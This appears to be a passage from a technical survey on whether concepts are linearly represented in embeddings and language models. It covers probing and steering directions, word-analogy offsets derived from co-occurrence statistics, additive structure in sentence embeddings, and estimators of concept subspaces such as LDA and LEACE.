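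The best probes scored a text with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the probe direction had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two did better than either, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

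### All features or some features

Smith distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions represent all the features a network uses, from a weak version, in which they represent some of those features.

One clear counterexample refutes the strong version, and *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) offers one in the circular arrangement of the days of the week. Smith's own objection is that a network's behavior may follow a rule that isn't stored anywhere in the network. A chess program can move its knights correctly through many small computations, none of which is a feature representing how knights move. Defending the strong version by saying that anything without a direction isn't a feature would make it true by definition.

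A single good example confirms the weak version, that some concepts are linearly represented, but no number of failures can refute it, because a defender can always say that the failed concept was not one of the "some". It also gives no reason to expect the next concept to have a direction, or the same concept to have one in the next model. Lee and colleagues point out that a result about gender in pairs such as "king" and "queen" does not necessarily apply to gender bias in sentences about nurses. Yet most papers that cite the hypothesis rely on the weak version.

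### A definition that a concept can fail

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with separate claims about single concepts. Besides the model, the place inside it, the concept and the distribution of texts, each claim must fix the concept's correct value for every text, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε. The model represents the concept linearly if there are weights W and a constant b for which

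average loss of (W × vector + b) against the correct value ≤ ε.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy. In the toy example, the weights (1, −0.75, 0) classify all four texts correctly, so they meet a tolerance of 0. If the restaurant labels are swapped, no weights classify more than three of the four texts correctly, so the claim fails at any tolerance below 0.25.

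If the error tolerance is too loose, a concept can count as linearly represented even when the classifier ignores the embedding. For example, if 90% of the texts are positive, a linear classifier with all weights set to 0 can meet a tolerance of 0.1 by guessing "positive" every time. Partial success is also hard to interpret without a stated tolerance. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used linear regression on sentence embeddings to predict how many separate propositions each sentence contains, and succeeded only partially. Whether embeddings represent that number linearly depends on how much error one allows.

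The average must cover new texts as well as the ones used to fit the weights, because a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,097 vectors, even if the labels are random.

The distribution of texts matters because a direction can represent a concept within one kind of data but not across kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image encoders by measuring how embeddings shifted between two and three in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. In every encoder, the displacements within each kind of picture agreed more than chance would predict. Directions from one kind of picture matched the displacements in another in only 47% of cases. In one encoder trained on labelled images, the average cosine was between 0.45 and 0.59 within each kind and at most 0.05 between kinds. Text embeddings may do better because text often names the shared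 concept, as in "three fingers", but a study of film reviews alone can't establish a general direction for praise.

Under the proposed definition, a representation is formed if the readout claim above holds, and used if later computation depends on it. To test use, researchers alter the vector to stand for a different value of the concept and check whether the model's output changes to match. A successful probe shows only that the representation is formed, since a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

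The layer where a probe reads a concept best can differ from the layer where steering works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied language models that also process images and sound. The best layer for probing varied widely between models, while the best layer for steering fell in a narrow middle-to-late band in all of them. In one model, steering had roughly 26 times as much effect at the best steering layer as at the best probing layer.

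A claim about displacement needs its own test, because the definition of formation does not include a constant displacement. There is a displacement only if researchers choose to add one to the vector.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true

Even with all of this fixed, a claim can depend on the coordinates used to write the vectors. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a representation should state which changes of coordinates merely redescribe it. They compare three groups of changes. Affine maps multiply every vector by the same invertible matrix and add a constant vector, so they can stretch some directions more than others. Similarities allow only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling. Isometries allow the same changes except scaling.

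The table shows what happens to three properties of the toy embeddings.

| Change | Group | Rank after centring | Cosine of sentiment and topic vectors | Length of sentiment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rotate and shift | Isometry | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Double every coordinate | Similarity | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Multiply first coordinate by 10 | Affine | 2 | 0.99 | 10 |

All of these changes preserve rank. Similarity transformations also preserve angles between displacement vectors, but only isometries preserve lengths. Even a shift, such as centring, changes the angles between the embeddings themselves.

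Displacement and readout vectors transform differently when the coordinates change. Multiplying every embedding by a matrix A also multiplies every displacement by A, but a readout vector must be multiplied by the transpose of A⁻¹ to keep giving the same values. Scaling the first toy coordinate by ten changes the displacement to (10, 0, 0) and the readout to (0.1, −0.75, 0). Both still work perfectly, but their cosine drops from 0.8 to 0.13. Whitening the embeddings would instead make the two vectors point in the same direction. Park and colleagues chose a special measure of angle, the causal inner product, partly to unite the two roles.

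Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert readouts into displacements consistently under every invertible linear map unless one first chooses a way to measure angles. Comparing a probe direction with a steering vector by cosine already assumes such a choice, even if both are lists of 4,096 numbers. Sadeghi and Becker followed the separate rules for readouts and displacements when they transferred directions from one language model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while transferred mean differences had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences.

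The choice of group is partly constrained, because the same model can often be written in several ways. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that applying an invertible matrix to a language model's final hidden states, and a compensating matrix to its output token vectors, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The predicted probabilities therefore don't determine the angles between those hidden states. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), by contrast, describes a theorem about some linear properties that, under certain conditions, hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

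One objection is that training produces one particular set of vectors, so their angles are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers should show that the same angles recur across training runs before drawing any broader conclusion.

Which geometric properties of text embeddings matter depends on how the vectors are used. If a search system ranks documents by cosine, rotating or uniformly scaling all the vectors leaves every ranking unchanged, but shifting them or stretching them unevenly can change it, so angles from the origin matter. If the vectors go only to a linear classifier that developers can refit, the classifier can undo any invertible affine map, so rank matters but angles have no fixed meaning.

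### Testing one statement about a text-embedding model

These distinctions should clarify statements like "Gemini Embedding 2 represents medical urgency linearly." Řeháček and colleagues tested this statement, and similar ones about three other embedding models, on Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website.

Embeddings depend on the instruction as well as the model, so both are needed to specify the vectors. Řeháček and colleagues measured agreement with the oncologists' grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large errors more than small ones. Gemini Embedding 2 scored 0.21 with no instruction and 0.65 with one that described medical urgency. But for psychological urgency, a general instruction reduced the score of Harrier, another embedding model, from 0.62 to 0.09.

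The location is the final embedding, scaled to length 1. The concept is urgency as the oncologists' written rules define it, based only on what a query explicitly reports. The single word "diarrhea" therefore gets a grade of 0, even though it can be a sign of a dangerous side effect. The main test uses 90 real queries from one hospital, in one language.

Řeháček and colleagues set no tolerance in advance, but their score of 0.65 can be compared with the oncologists' agreement with each other, which was 0.78, and with the 0.72 scored by a language model with 120 billion parameters. The 0.65 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of 13 combinations of model and instruction, chosen on the same 90 queries.

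These results support a readout claim, even though the direction was estimated as a displacement. Řeháček and colleagues averaged 427 differences between embeddings of high-urgency and low-urgency queries, most of them matched by topic, and scored each query by the dot product of its embedding with this average. As in the toy example, such a score can also reflect other concepts. The directions for medical and psychological urgency had cosines of 0.40 to 0.60, and topic explained 12% of the variation in the medical score. A readout fitted to cancel such influences might do better.

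The evidence for constant displacement is weaker. When Řeháček and colleagues changed only the urgency of a query, its score moved the right way in at least 94% of cases. It also moved 3.7 times as far as when they paraphrased the query. This rules out frequent reversals like the one in the swapped toy example. But the score only measures movement along one direction, and the embeddings could have moved in other directions that differed from query to query.

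A third scale, the sensitivity of the topic, shows why a failed probe doesn't refute a readout claim. The best displacement direction scored only 0.49, while a fitted linear classifier reached 0.58. None of the high-sensitivity queries had a low-sensitivity partner on the same topic, and topic explained 81% of the variation in the score, so the method had mostly found the difference between medical and administrative queries. Lee and colleagues' definition requires only that some suitable weights exist, and one poor estimate doesn't show that there are none.

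The embedding is the model's output, so no later computation inside the model can use it, and altering it changes the output trivially. To test whether a concept's representation is used, researchers can either alter a hidden state at an earlier layer and check whether the final embedding moves as expected, or treat the system that receives the embedding as part of the model. Under the second approach, a score computed directly from the urgency direction uses that direction by design. A search system would use the representation if shifting a query's embedding along the urgency displacement brought up more urgent documents on the same topic.

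Suppose the query in the toy example is a film complaint, and the system ranks the four texts by cosine without centring. Adding the displacement (2, 0, 0) to the query makes film praise the top result, with a cosine of 1. Adding 1.28 times the readout vector changes the sentiment by the same amount but makes restaurant praise the top result, with a cosine of 0.93 compared with 0.90 for film praise.

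A probe can also recover a concept perfectly even when that concept barely affects search scores. If the sentiment vector were (0.01, 0, 0), the weights (100, −75, 0) would still recover sentiment exactly. But film praise and film complaint would have a cosine above 0.9999, so switching a query from one to the other would barely change the scores.

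## Why some relations between words become constant offsets

The oldest evidence for constant offsets dates from 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that the word vectors in every pair with the same relation, such as singular to plural, differ by roughly the same offset. In the best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) explains that their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an early kind of language model. The network had learned only to predict text, so the offsets need an explanation.

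### Scoring an analogy

To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program calculates king − man + woman and returns the word whose vector is nearest to the result. Programs normally exclude the three words in the question from this search. Only one answer counts as correct.

In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) tested word vectors on 18,041 analogy questions from the standard Google test set. About 8,000 concern meaning, and about 10,000 concern grammar ("run is to runs as walk is to what?"). With vectors trained on Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 68,430 words, the skip-gram version of word2vec answered 70% correctly and GloVe 73%, while random guesses would almost never be right.

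### From co-occurrence to offsets

The usual explanation starts from the way word2vec learns. Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, w for its role as the current word and c for its role as a neighbour, or context word. For every real pair of neighbours in the text, the program draws k random pairs. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product w · c is high for real pairs and low for random ones. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the training loss is lowest when

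w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k.

Here P(w, c) is the probability that a pair drawn from the text consists of the words w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the probabilities of each word separately. The formula follows because training fits the dot product to the log odds that a pair is real. The pair (w, c) occurs among real pairs in proportion to P(w, c) and among random pairs in proportion to k P(w) P(c), so the odds are the ratio of the two. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and log 2 if they occur together twice as often as that.

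Subtracting the formula for "queen" from the formula for "king" cancels k and P(c):

(w_king − w_queen) · c = log [ P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ].

The same holds for "man" and "woman". Suppose the two ratios match for every context word, so that if "he" is five times as common near "king" as near "queen", it is also five times as common near "man" as near "woman". The two offsets then have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the offsets must be identical.

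The invented figures below show how many times more often than chance each word occurs near "he" and "throne".

| Word | Near "he" | Near "throne" | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.6 | 0.5 | (0.47, −0.69) |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.5 | (−0.92, −0.69) |
| king | 2.4 | 30 | (0.88, 3.40) |
| queen | 0.6 | 30 | (−0.51, 3.40) |

In both pairs, the figure for "he" is four times as large for the male word as for the female word. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so with them king − man + woman gives (−0.51, 3.40), exactly the vector for "queen". With the raw figures, the same sum gives 1.2 for "he", twice the true value.

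### Where the derivation fails

The argument rests on four assumptions, and most of them fail to some degree.

| Assumption | In real word vectors |
|---|---|
| Every dot product reaches its ideal value | A few hundred coordinates cannot reproduce the figures for thousands of words |
| Every pair of words occurs together at least once | Many pairs never do, so their ideal value is minus infinity |
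| The context vectors span the whole space | Usually true, because words far outnumber coordinates |
| The ratios match for every context word | Only roughly true: "Elizabeth" separates "queen" from "king" far better than "woman" from "man" |

The failure to reach the ideal values matters for analogies. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained 200-coordinate word2vec vectors for 10,000 words on Wikipedia, and these solved 68.0% of the Google analogies. They also calculated the PMI table directly and took its best 200-coordinate approximation by least squares, which solved 8.4%. Pairs that rarely or never occur together have extremely negative PMI, and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on them. Setting all negative values to 0 raised the score only to 50.6%.

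Word2vec must therefore be learning something other than the best least-squares fit to PMI. Karkada and colleagues simplify its loss by approximating it for short vectors, which is how training starts. With suitable weights on the word pairs, the resulting model fits its dot products to

2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r = P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)).

For r near 1, this is almost the same as log r. At r = 2, it is 0.67 and log r is 0.69. But it stays between −2 and 2, so pairs that never occur together no longer dominate. The best 200-coordinate approximation to this table solves 66.3% of the analogies, nearly as many as word2vec. The new formula converts equal ratios into nearly equal differences. In the example above, it predicts −0.495 for "queen" near "he", and the true value is −0.500.

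The logarithm also works well once infinite values are avoided. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) added 0.01 to each ratio before taking its logarithm. Vectors built from these values solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

### Why offsets survive a poor fit

Arora and colleagues found an average error of 17% when they fitted dot products to PMI, and they offer an explanation for why the offsets survive. Even moderate errors ought to ruin analogies, because the best wrong answer is often only slightly further away than the right one.

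In their model, the topic of a text is a point t that drifts slowly and at random over a sphere, and the chance of a word with vector v appearing is proportional to e^(v · t). Neighbouring words share almost the same t. The probability of seeing words with vectors v and v′ together is therefore proportional to the average of e^((v + v′) · t) over the sphere. By symmetry, this average depends only on the length of v + v′, and its logarithm is about |v + v′|²/2d, where d is the number of coordinates. The corresponding terms for the single words are |v|²/2d and |v′|²/2d. Subtracting them leaves

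PMI ≈ (v · v′)/d.

Unlike Levy and Goldberg's result, this holds even when the vectors have far fewer coordinates than there are words.

Each context word then gives one equation for the offset between two words. With tens of thousands of equations and a few hundred unknown coordinates, the errors largely average out. Arora and colleagues prove that this averaging multiplies the relative error by about √(d/n), where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of words, provided that the errors are unrelated to the word vectors and the cloud of vectors is not too flat in any direction. With 300 coordinates and the vocabulary they used, that factor is about 0.07.

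Measured offsets are still very noisy. For each relation in the test, Arora and colleagues found the single direction that best fits all its offsets. Individual offsets had an average cosine of 0.51 with this direction, so the part specific to each pair is about 1.7 times as long as the shared part. Some of the pair-specific part is error, and some reflects real differences between the words, since a king and a queen differ in more than gender. When they replaced single offsets with directions estimated from groups of similar pairs in the test, the skip-gram score rose from 70% to 80%. They call this cheating because it exploits the test's repeated relations.

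Karkada and colleagues found the same pattern of a shared vector plus apparently random noise in sets of about 30 word pairs. The shared vector was a mixture of several principal components of the word vectors. For pairs of verb forms such as "went" and "going", many of those components related to history or change over time. In their simplified model, training adds components one at a time, starting with the strongest, and the first few correspond to broad topics such as biography, government and geography. At first, adding components strengthens the shared vector relative to the noise, but later ones add mostly noise. Scores can stay high even then, because the words also move further apart, leaving fewer wrong answers near the predicted point.

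Korchinski and colleagues object that the random-topic model assumes word vectors are spread equally in all directions. This would make the main eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, but the measured ones vary widely. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that the model uses the same vector for a word and for its role as context. This is possible only if the PMI table has no negative eigenvalues, and real tables have them. However, the vectors do not have to be spread perfectly evenly for the errors to average out. In the vectors of Arora and colleagues, the smallest singular value was about a third of the root-mean-square value, which is enough for their proof.

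### Why the ratios match at all

Arora and colleagues assume that the probability ratios roughly match. Allen and Hospedales try to derive the match from what an analogy means. They define {king, woman} as a paraphrase of {queen, man} if the words near both "king" and "woman" are distributed like the words near both "queen" and "man". They prove that the vector for "queen" differs from king − man + woman by the error in this paraphrase, plus terms for any statistical dependence within each pair. In the corpus they examined, the total error was smaller for "queen" than for other candidates.

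Their equation holds for any four words, related or not. For each context word c, the errors add up to the logarithm of

P(c | queen) P(c | man) / [ P(c | king) P(c | woman) ],

which is 0 exactly when the original ratios match. The proof therefore breaks the mismatch into interpretable parts, but it doesn't say why the mismatch should be small for gender and large for some other relation.

Korchinski and colleagues propose a reason. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. The ratio P(w, c)/(P(w) P(c)) is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum. Each term of the sum has the form

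δ + η(a + b) + γab,

where a and b are +1 or −1 depending on whether each of the two words has the attribute, and the Greek letters are constants for that attribute. For a fixed context word, b is fixed, so PMI depends on the other word only through a weighted sum of its attributes. Changing one attribute therefore always adds the same vector. With m attributes, the PMI table has rank at most m + 1, and analogies hold exactly once the vectors have about m coordinates. The raw ratios lack this property because multiplying out the product creates terms for combinations such as "royal and feminine".

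The model also explains a puzzling result from Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), who found that an offset persists even after removing all direct co-occurrences between the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries. Just 256 of those entries are for pairs that differ only in gender, and the rest still determine the offset. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wikipedia data and found little loss of accuracy. The gender offset seems to come almost entirely from how each word relates to the rest of the vocabulary, rather than from sentences that mention both members of a pair.

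In simulations, the analogies also held despite random noise and the deletion of 85% of the words. Those tests don't cover systematic departures from independence, such as an attribute whose effect depends on another attribute. The model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy.

### Criticism of the analogy test

The Google test may overstate how well embeddings solve analogies. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe solved 75% of analogies in earlier tests but under 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016.

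Linzen pointed out in 2016 that excluding the question's own words also inflates scores. The cosines that Arora and colleagues measured suggest how large this effect could be. If two offsets each have a cosine of 0.51 with a shared direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.51², or 0.26. Suppose the offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" both have length L. Adding the first to "king" gives a point at distance L from "king" and L√(2 − 2 × 0.26), or about 1.2L, from "queen". The nearest word would be "king", and the program returns "queen" only because "king" is excluded.

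If two offsets have equal length, the right answer is closer to the predicted point than the starting word is only when the cosine between the offsets exceeds 0.5. That cosine is roughly the product of each offset's cosine with the relation's shared direction. Across the 14 relations in the test, the average cosine with the shared direction ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. By this rough calculation, two typical offsets would exceed 0.5 only in the most regular relation, where 0.72² is 0.52. In the others, a correct answer depends partly on the right word already being one of the starting word's nearest neighbours, as "queen" is for "king".

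The offsets still share a common part, since twenty unrelated offsets would have an average cosine of only about 0.2 with their mean direction, far below 0.51. Researchers try to remove this shared part when they project a gender direction out of word vectors. An analogy score depends on both how regular the offset is and how close the words are, so the cosines are better evidence of constant displacement.

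### The same argument for language models

A language model's last step resembles word2vec. If h is the final hidden state for a text x, and u(y) is the output vector for a token y, the probability of y coming next is proportional to e^(h · u(y)). This step is called the softmax. Comparing two possible next tokens gives

h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ],

with the preceding text in place of the context word. If "queen" and "king" have the same ratio as "woman" and "man" after every text, the output vectors have equal offsets, provided that the hidden states span the space.

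Jiang and colleagues (2024) start from this formula and argue that the softmax and the usual training loss together encourage linear representations. Lee and colleagues stress that the result applies only to the last layer, because earlier hidden states reach the output through further non-linear steps. They also cite studies in which sentiment was easiest to read and to steer in the middle layers, which the softmax argument can't explain on its own.

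For text-embedding models, the contrastive loss has the same exponential form. If the negatives are random texts, the loss is lowest when the cosine divided by the temperature equals the PMI of the two texts plus a constant for each anchor. The dot product of a query with the difference between the embeddings of a positive and a negative review would then reflect how much more often the query goes with one review than with the other. For sentiment to have a constant displacement, each query's ratio would have to be the same for film and restaurant reviews. A query about disappointing evenings might come close, but a query about rude waiters would not, since it would separate restaurant complaints from restaurant praise but barely separate bad film reviews from good ones. Actual training uses deliberately difficult negatives and a limited number of coordinates, so this is only a rough guide.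 Karkada and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to contrastive losses, but they note that the course of training is harder to solve when the inputs are more complex than single words.

Some relations appear to have no linear representation in language models. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive. Park, Choe and Veitch found no direction in Llama 2 for the relation between a whole and its parts.

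The link with co-occurrence seems to conflict with the word-vector experiments, in which removing the pairs made little difference. One possible reason is that the relations are of different kinds. Many sentences show that "queen" is feminine without mentioning a king, but a model can hardly learn who runs a company except from texts that name both the person and the company. Pairs that often occur together also tend to contain common words, so the correlation doesn't establish that co-occurrence itself produces the linear structure.

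### Adding up concepts in sentence embeddings

Word analogies are a poor test of models built to embed whole sentences. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sentence embeddings are sums of concept vectors, using 2,458 requests to a virtual assistant, each with three or four labels from a list of 47. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels genre, theatre name and location.

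The sentences contained 90 different combinations of labels. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination. They then left out each combination in turn, used least squares to fit one vector per label to the other 89 averages, and compared the sum of the missing combination's label vectors with its true average. As a null model, they repeated the procedure with 100 random shuffles of the labels, which shows how well the sums would do if the labels had no connection to the embeddings.

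The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and true vectors, and how often the true vector was among the five nearest to the prediction.

| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Top five | Top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (MiniLM) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2, averaged hidden states | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

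All the differences from the shuffled labels are statistically significant. Llama 2's cosine of 0.94 is only 0.12 above the 0.82 from shuffled labels, which is probably so high because the vectors share a large mean. A similar test used word2vec vectors for 278 words, treating "weightily", for example, as weight + y + ly. The average cosine was only 0.44, but this was still higher than in any shuffled run.

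For sentences, a sum of label vectors predicts the average embedding of a new combination of labels fairly well. This doesn't show that the embedding of an individual sentence is a sum of concept vectors, because each average covers about 27 sentences, and averaging removes much of the variation that the labels don't explain.

The success may also owe more to shared vocabulary than to anything the models learned about meaning. Guo and colleagues tested every layer of SBERT. At layer 0, where the vector is essentially an average of token embeddings, the true vector was among the top five 59% of the time, the same as at the final layer. The best layer reached 66%. In a separate test, BERT scored 44% before any training and 48% after two million training steps. Requests that mention a cinema tend to contain words like "movie" and "playing", so even a random network gives them related vectors.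 Shuffling the labels removes the effects of both shared words and shared concepts, so comparing against the null model cannot separate the two.

The cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 in SBERT's last layer. Most of this fall seems to reflect a smaller shared component, because the cosine for shuffled labels falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, and the top-five rate falls only from 62% to 59%. Guo and colleagues instead conclude from the lower cosine that additive structure weakens in that layer.

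The labels also record only which kinds of detail a request mentions. They don't distinguish Newark from Boston, or requesting a film from refusing one, and they can't show whether an embedding encodes which property belongs to which object. An experiment closer to the work on word-vector offsets would change one detail in each of many sentences, leave the rest the same, and measure how similar the resulting displacements are.

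## Estimating a concept subspace, and when the answer is unique

We know the concept directions in the toy example because we chose them. With real embeddings, researchers have to estimate the directions from a sample of labelled texts, and different methods can return different directions from the same data. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compare five methods from research on probing and on removing concepts.

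### The estimators and what each optimises

Suppose a concept has K values, such as two sentiments or 28 professions. Let μₖ be the mean embedding of the texts with value k, S the average covariance matrix of the texts that share a value, and B the covariance matrix of the K means. Let C be the matrix of covariances between the embedding's coordinates and the labels, with one column per value. The table includes the five methods and two simpler ones.

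| Estimator | Formula | What it optimises | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | μ₁ − μ₂ | Fit of a single displacement between two values | 1 |
| Pair differences | Top principal components of the differences within matched pairs | Share of the differences' squared length inside the subspace | Chosen by the researcher, at most the number of pairs |
| Logistic regression | Weights wₖ, with P(k given x) proportional to e^(wₖ · x + bₖ) | Probability of the correct labels | K − 1 |
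| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Top eigenvectors of S⁻¹B | Variance between classes relative to variance within them | K − 1 |
| Class centroids | Span of μ₁, …, μ_K | Share of the means' squared length inside the subspace | K, or K − 1 after centring |
| Label covariance | Span of the columns of C | Covariance with the labels | K − 1 |
| LEACE | M⁻¹UUᵀM | Smallest average change that achieves linear erasure | K − 1 |

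The dimensions in the table are upper limits. K class means have at most K − 1 independent differences. Logistic regression has K weight vectors, but adding the same vector to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only their differences matter, and at most K − 1 of those are independent.

LEACE whitens the embeddings with the matrix M, uses U to project them onto the directions that covary with the labels, and undoes the whitening with M⁻¹. The resulting projection is generally oblique, meaning that the part it removes is not perpendicular to the part it leaves.

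Label covariance and centred centroids always give the same subspace, because column k of C equals the share of texts with value k multiplied by the difference between μₖ and the overall mean. With two values, both give the difference of means. The part of each embedding that LEACE removes also lies in this subspace. Centring matters, but the centroid formula that Naowarat and colleagues print omits it. In the toy example, the uncentred centroids are (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 2), which span a plane that includes (0, 0, 1), a direction with no information about sentiment.

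Centring pair differences removes any displacement that all the pairs share. In the toy example, turning a complaint into praise adds (2, 0, 0) for both topics. Standard PCA software subtracts the mean difference first, which leaves only zeros, so researchers have to skip that step to find a constant displacement.

A dominant first component also needs to be compared with chance, because a small set of differences always has a largest component. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Dev, 2020) compared the singular values for male-female pairs of word vectors with those for random pairs of words and for random vectors. For ten unrelated differences in 300 dimensions, the first component would account for about 13% of their total squared length. If the ten differences had the typical pairwise cosine of 0.26 estimated earlier for word analogies, the share would be about 33%.

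### The estimators on the toy example

The mean embedding is (1, 0, 2) for praise and (−1, 0, 2) for complaints, so the difference of means points along (1, 0, 0), the true displacement direction.

Logistic regression gives a different answer. A straight boundary separates praise from complaints perfectly, so lengthening a weight vector that separates them always raises the probability of the correct labels, and the fit has no finite optimum. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches that of a maximum-margin classifier, which maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest text. Along (1, 0, 0), the four centred texts score 1.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.6, so the margin is 0.4. Along (0.8, −0.6, 0), both praise texts score 0.8 and both complaints score −0.8, so the margin is 0.8, the largest for any direction. This second direction is the earlier readout vector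 (1, −0.75, 0) scaled to length 1.

LDA also leads to (0.8, −0.6, 0). Texts with the same sentiment differ only along the topic vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the variance within each class is 0 along the perpendicular direction, and the ratio that LDA maximises is infinite. The matrix S has no inverse in this case. The usual remedy, called regularisation, adds a constant λ to every variance and uses

(S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

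where I is the identity matrix. With λ close to 0, the result is close to (0.8, −0.6, 0). With λ = 1 it points along (0.96, −0.28, 0), and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. A researcher who reports only "the LDA direction" has therefore left out a setting that can move the answer by up to 37 degrees.

LEACE measures sentiment with the readout (1, −0.75, 0), then subtracts the displacement (1, 0, 0) multiplied by that measurement. Restaurant praise, (0.4, −0.8, 0) after centring, has a sentiment of 1, so LEACE leaves (−0.6, −0.8, 0), which is exactly the part that topic contributes. A perpendicular projection along (1, 0, 0) would remove only 0.4 units and leave (0, −0.8, 0), shrinking the topic part from length 1 to 0.8.

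### When topic and sentiment are correlated in the sample

So far the four combinations have been equally common. Suppose instead that 40% of the sample is film praise, 40% is restaurant complaints, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The average topic value is then 0.6 for praise and −0.6 for complaints, and the difference of means becomes

2(1, 0, 0) + 1.2(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.72, 0.96, 0).

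This estimate is about 19 degrees away from the true displacement, tilted towards the topic vector. In general, with balanced labels, the estimate equals twice the sentiment vector plus 2ρ times the topic vector, where ρ is the correlation between the two concepts. More data of the same kind does not reduce the tilt, because the tilt comes from the sample's composition.

The maximum-margin direction stays at (0.8, −0.6, 0) because it depends on where the texts lie, not on how common they are, but it would also move if the rarer combinations were missing. Researchers can correct the difference of means by giving all four combinations equal weight, or by comparing only texts on the same topic. Both corrections require knowing each text's topic. The topic-sensitivity scale of Řeháček and colleagues was wrong because it lacked such comparisons.

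Unknown differences between texts are harder to handle. Averaging the differences of many diverse pairs cancels random differences but not a shift that accompanies every change of the concept. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, argue that everything other than the concept fluctuates from pair to pair and cancels out, so the average is parallel to the concept's readout vector. The toy example shows a gap in this argument. Every pair differs by (2, 0, 0), so nothing fluctuates, yet the average isn't parallel to the readout vector (1, −0.75, 0).

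The mean difference can still be more useful than a probe's weight vector for changing a model's behaviour. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA scored 25.7%. Adding a probe's weight vector to its hidden states raised the score to 27.0%, while adding the mean difference between true and false answers instead raised it to 28.8%. Rajendran and colleagues reached 29.5% by giving more weight to pairs that resembled the question, but this also disturbed the model's other predictions more.

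### Too few examples for the number of coordinates

Even a balanced sample gives the wrong direction if it is too small. For the difference of means, the expected squared error is 2V/n, where n is the number of texts in each class and V is the total variance within a class, summed over all coordinates. The number of coordinates affects this error only through V. Suppose V is 1 and the true means are 0.2 apart. With 50 texts per class, the expected squared error is 0.04, which equals the squared distance between the true means, and the estimate has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the true direction. The cosine rises to 0.95 with 500 texts per class and 0.995 with 5,000.

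LDA has a further problem because it inverts an estimated covariance matrix. In a limited sample, some directions happen to vary less than they do in the full population, and inversion gives them too much weight. If the embeddings are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and the difference of means is known exactly, the cosine between the estimated LDA direction and the correct one is about √(1 − D/N), where D is the ambient dimension and N is the total number of texts. With 1,024 coordinates, it is 0.71 for 2,048 texts and 0.95 for 10,240. With fewer texts than coordinates, the matrix has no inverse, so LDA needs regularisation.

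Logistic regression can reach high training accuracy even when it fails to find the concept, because a probe with enough coordinates can separate randomly labelled texts. Naowarat and colleagues therefore use three separate sets of texts, one to estimate the subspace, one to train the classifiers that test it, and one to score those classifiers.

Knowing the subspace in advance would greatly reduce the error caused by noisy labels. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that this error is proportional to √(r/N) when a concept's weights are estimated from N examples inside a subspace of dimension r. With the same number of examples, the error would be about 7.5 times as large if the weights were estimated in all 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state rather than in a subspace of 73.

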